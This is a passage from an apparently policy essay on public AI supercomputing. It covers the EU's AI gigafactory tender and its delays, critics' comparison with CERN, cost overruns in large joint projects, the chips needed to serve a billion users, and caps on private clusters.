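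EuroHPC has grown since then. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips and is among the ten most powerful systems in the TOP500 ranking, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The ranking makes public machines look stronger relative to private ones than they are, because it includes only systems whose owners submit results, and many companies don't. If all of JUPITER's chips ran one job for 100 days, they could complete about 8×10^25 FLOP, four times the amount used to train GPT-4. But scientists across Europe share the machine, so a run that size would keep other users off it for the full 100 days.

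The EU's next step is to build "AI gigafactories", and in July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. The four smaller sites can start below that size. Their first phase only has to match Europe's most powerful existing AI Factory, the EU's name for its AI supercomputing centres, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

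Company-led consortia would build and run the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which governments would not own. Public bodies would promise in advance to buy time on the chips. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), this promise should attract more than €20 billion of private money on top of about €10 billion of public money. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU will commit to buying time worth at most 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that national governments must at least match this. Only €1 billion of the EU's share is firm, and another €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that member states have not agreed. The combined €30 billion equals about 17 days of the four American companies' capital spending.

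EuroHPC has repeatedly postponed the deadline for gigafactory bids, first from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived by 22 October, though this shows little because bidders for large contracts usually wait until the last days. The EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) then extended the deadline to 4 February 2027 for one of two groups of sites, so that governments could finish their national budget procedures. Everyone who had already submitted or drafted a bid had to enter it again. Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that a manager at České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that hopes to build a gigafactory, complained that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional. It adds that the Commission originally wanted to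 invest €20 billion, twice the present sum.

EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to start operating within 18 months, or by about the third quarter of 2028. In November 2025 the *Blueprint* forecast five of them by 2027.

### Why critics say this is not a CERN

The Commission has described the gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens, who lead a European network of AI laboratories, accuse it of playing with words. They give six reasons for CERN's success:

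- A treaty created it.
- It is independent of industry, single governments and the Commission, and takes only public money.
- Each member country sends both a scientist and a political delegate to its governing body.
- Its funding is large, stable and long-term.
- It concentrates people and machines in one place.
- Scientists come for a while and take what they learn back home.

They were writing before the July tender, since CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) discussed their article in February. The tender supports them on at least four of the six points. The gigafactories are based on contracts, industry leads them, most of the EU money is uncertain, and the sites would be spread over at least seven countries. Open Future points out that American cloud companies may be founding customers, exempt from some of the rules meant to protect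 European independence. The chips would be American too, since the EU has letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

Hoos and Irgens want Europe to catch up and do not propose closing anybody's clusters, but their list matters even more for an exclusive facility. If the world had only one place to train large models, a budget dispute in one capital could stop all such training, and a private partner could gain control of a facility that had no substitute.

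*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies outside the United States and China, which it calls "bridge powers", could build frontier models by pooling chips, researchers and data. They would start far behind the United States. By the paper's count, the other G7 countries had computing power equal to 79,000 H100s in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The paper does not predict that bridge powers will match American spending soon. Its plan, which remains a proposal, relies on better use of fewer chips, citing DeepSeek, and on demand from industries that need unusually reliable AI.

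### American government machines

The US Department of Energy has a longer record of running large clusters. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, has about 38,000 AMD processors and cost about $600 million. In 2022 it became the first machine to perform a quintillion high-precision calculations a second on the standard test. El Capitan, at Livermore in California, is used mainly for nuclear weapons work. These machines show that a government can run very large clusters reliably, usually through a contractor, though they are small compared with AI companies' newest sites.

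Aurora, at Argonne near Chicago, went less well. Intel won the contract in 2015 and was due to deliver the machine in 2018, but it abandoned the chip that the design depended on. The Department of Energy changed the plan to a much more powerful machine due in 2021, and researchers got full access in January 2025. Intel, a private company, caused most of that delay, but the department had tied the project to one supplier's unfinished chip. A company in a hurry might have replaced it sooner.

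In 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and asked Nvidia and Oracle to help pay for it. Governments in both the US and Europe that want clusters of this size have turned to private money, because they have little choice without paying customers or a law that closes other clusters.

### Late and over budget

The joint projects that planners most often cite as models all ran late.

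| Project | Planned start | What happened | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider at CERN | 2005 | First beam in 2008, then an accident that closed it until late 2009 | Accelerator budget of 2.6 billion Swiss francs, about a fifth too low by a 2001 review |
| ITER | First plasma in 2016 | Members now plan to begin research in 2034 | About €5 billion in 2006, more than €20 billion on later estimates |
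| F-35 | In service 2010–2012 | In service 2015–2019 | $233 billion in 2001, $396 billion in 2012 for fewer aircraft |

Haydn Belfield models his allied partnership on the F-35 and puts the cost of researching the aircraft at $400 billion. That is almost certainly the price of the whole programme. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office put development at about $55 billion, 60 per cent more than the 2001 estimate, with most of the remaining $341 billion going on the purchase of 2,457 aircraft. The $55 billion is still one and a half times the cost of the European laboratory, but it is a much weaker precedent for allies spending hundreds of billions on joint research. The eight partner countries contributed only about $5 billion to development, less than a tenth of its cost.

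The three projects went wrong for different reasons. ITER's members make parts in their own countries, partly so that each gains experience and jobs, and in 2022 engineers found that sections of the reactor vessel did not meet the agreed dimensions. CERN kept more central control and had much smaller overruns. An AI project would risk ITER's problems if each member insisted on making part of the cluster. Belfield's design shares out subcontracts, and MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would put half of its compute outside the United States.

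An AI cluster consists mostly of standard chips that a buyer can order, so building one is more like making a large purchase than building a fusion reactor. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, call late infrastructure a chronic problem in the EU, from energy to cloud computing, and suggest recruiting managers who have built such clusters for companies.

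A delay of a few years would put a public laboratory far behind its private competitors. On the *Blueprint*'s projections, the cost of the leading cluster nearly doubles every year. The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and if one opened three and a half years later, it would need about nine times its original budget to keep the same position relative to the leader. This supports the prediction in *A CERN for AI is a distraction* that a public laboratory would end up generations behind unless everyone else paused. An exclusive facility would have no domestic competitors to fall behind, but if the ban covered only one country, laboratories abroad would still pull ahead during the delay.

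Governments can move fast if they think the matter is urgent enough. The Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb less than three years after General Groves was appointed to lead it. The army spent freely, hired companies such as DuPont to build the plants, and pursued several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. A government could do the same with AI, but only if it believed that losing time was worse than wasting money, and that belief would also make it more likely to be careless.

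### Serving a billion users

Unlike Los Alamos, an exclusive AI facility would have to deal with a product that ordinary people use every day. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users, so a law that simply closed private clusters above a certain size would cut many of them off.

The number of chips needed depends heavily on how people use AI. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the calculation is:

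chips = users × tokens per user per day ÷ (tokens per chip per second × 86,400 × share of the day each chip is busy)

If a billion people each received 5,000 tokens a day from H100s that produce 500 tokens a second and are busy half the time, serving them would take about 230,000 chips. At $31,000 a chip, that would cost about $7 billion, nearly EuroHPC's entire seven-year budget. If 100 million people instead had AI agents that worked all day and each produced a million tokens a day, serving them would take about 4.6 million chips, costing over $140 billion. These inputs are invented, and efficient models would need fewer chips, but the comparison shows how easily the demand from agents could exceed a public budget.

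The simplest option is to let companies keep clusters that only run finished models. Users would notice little change, and governments would have to fund only the training site. But companies would still have hundreds of thousands of chips that could train a model if inspections lapsed, so the rule would depend on the same checks as licensing.

If inference moved into the public sites, the facility's managers would run a service on which much of the economy depended. Funding might be easier to find than it looks, because users would pay for the service and a monopoly could charge enough to cover its chips. A bigger objection is that a government would hold the private conversations of a billion people and could cut off anyone's access. Companies could instead rent space at the site and keep their own customers, which would limit what officials saw if the contracts and encryption were good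 enough.

Serving a billion users would also weaken security, because a connection with enough capacity for their answers could be used to steal a model in a few hours. An operator could train new models at an isolated site and serve older ones from a connected site. This would make the strongest model safer but keep it from users.

**Split inference into small private clusters.** One user's request does not depend on another's, so a company can serve its customers from many separate buildings. How many depends on the cap:

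| Largest private cluster allowed | Sites for 230,000 chips | Sites for 4.6 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | about 14,500 | about 290,000 |
| 10,000 H100s | 23 | about 460 |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 | 46 |

With a cap of 10,000 chips, as in Miotti's *A Narrow Path*, companies could split their computing among sites below the cap without much loss, and many already spread their servers over dozens of sites. With a cap of 16 chips, splitting it would be wasteful and hard to police. Each site would need its own power, cooling and repairs, and a copy of the weights that somebody could steal. Scher and colleagues, who propose a cap that low, would instead let large inference clusters continue under inspection.

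The looser cap also makes evasion easier, because a company serving users from hundreds of such sites would already own far more than the 29 it would need to combine for a forbidden run.

A government could instead reduce inference by taxing it or by letting private firms run only smaller models. That would make enforcement easier, but ordinary users would get less help with work, study and health. Every proposal for an exclusive facility has at least one of these drawbacks. The least disruptive version would keep training as a public monopoly and allow inference at inspected private sites, but it would need almost as many inspectors as a licensing regime.

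### What pooling saves and what it loses

The *Blueprint* argues that pooling saves countries money because training a model costs the same however many people use it, although the cost of serving it grows with the number of users. If ten countries share one model, each pays a tenth of the training cost. Small and mid-sized countries gain most, because none of them could keep up with the frontier alone.

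For the United States, the saving from a merger would be small compared with what its largest technology companies invest. The *Blueprint* projects that the leading training run of 2026 will cost about $1.1 billion. Replacing five such runs by separate companies with one would save $4.4 billion, or 0.6 per cent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest this year. Companies also repeat one another's experiments, which may cost much more than the final run. Even if avoiding that duplication made the total saving ten times as large, it would be about 6 per cent of the planned investment.

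Repetition also has some value, because when several teams attack the same problem, one may find a cheaper way, as DeepSeek did, and a buyer can compare their results. Juijn and colleagues reply that companies mostly copy each other and neglect riskier approaches that might produce more trustworthy AI. They propose that one public laboratory run three to ten research programmes and divide its compute among them. A monopoly could keep some rivalry in the same way. The US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos. But the two laboratories answered to the same customer, whose mistakes would have affected both.

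### Hiring the people

Companies can offer top researchers millions of dollars in shares. Juijn and colleagues budgeted an average of €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 staff, which is generous for a public body. If the laboratory had to pay an average of €2 million, the three-year staff bill would rise from €4.5 billion to €18 billion, and the total cost by 43 per cent.

European institutions also have restrictive hiring rules. The Centre for Future Generations suggests making the laboratory a joint undertaking, the legal form EuroHPC uses, partly to avoid those rules. Reddel and Pataki think well-known scientists would attract others, and point to the British and American AI safety institutes, which recruited the prominent researchers Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. But those institutes mostly test models, and need far fewer people than a laboratory that builds them.

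According to the *Blueprint*, 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This is encouraging for a multinational project, but the count includes people who moved to California years ago and may not want to return.

An exclusive facility would have an advantage over ordinary public laboratories in recruiting, because anyone who wanted to train frontier models would have to work there. The advantage would be weaker under a national ban than a worldwide one, because the best people could emigrate. But staff who could not do this work elsewhere would have less power to object to how the facility treated them or what it was building. MAGIC would also monitor their private lives and bar them from similar work after they left. Many researchers might move to another field instead.

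### Whether delay counts as a cost

People who want AI to develop more slowly may see late construction, cautious procurement and unfilled posts as benefits. They are right if the ban holds elsewhere and researchers use the extra time to make AI safer. The delays to Europe's gigafactories meet neither condition, because American and Chinese companies keep building, so researchers gain no extra time.

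Even under a worldwide ban, bad management would be a crude way to slow AI development, because a shortage of chips or staff delays safety work and medical research along with dangerous training runs. If a facility opened years late and over budget, its managers would also have to justify it to the governments that paid for it, and the quickest way to do that would be to train a larger model. Governments that want a slower pace could get it more reliably by writing limits on each step into the facility's charter and building it as well as they can.
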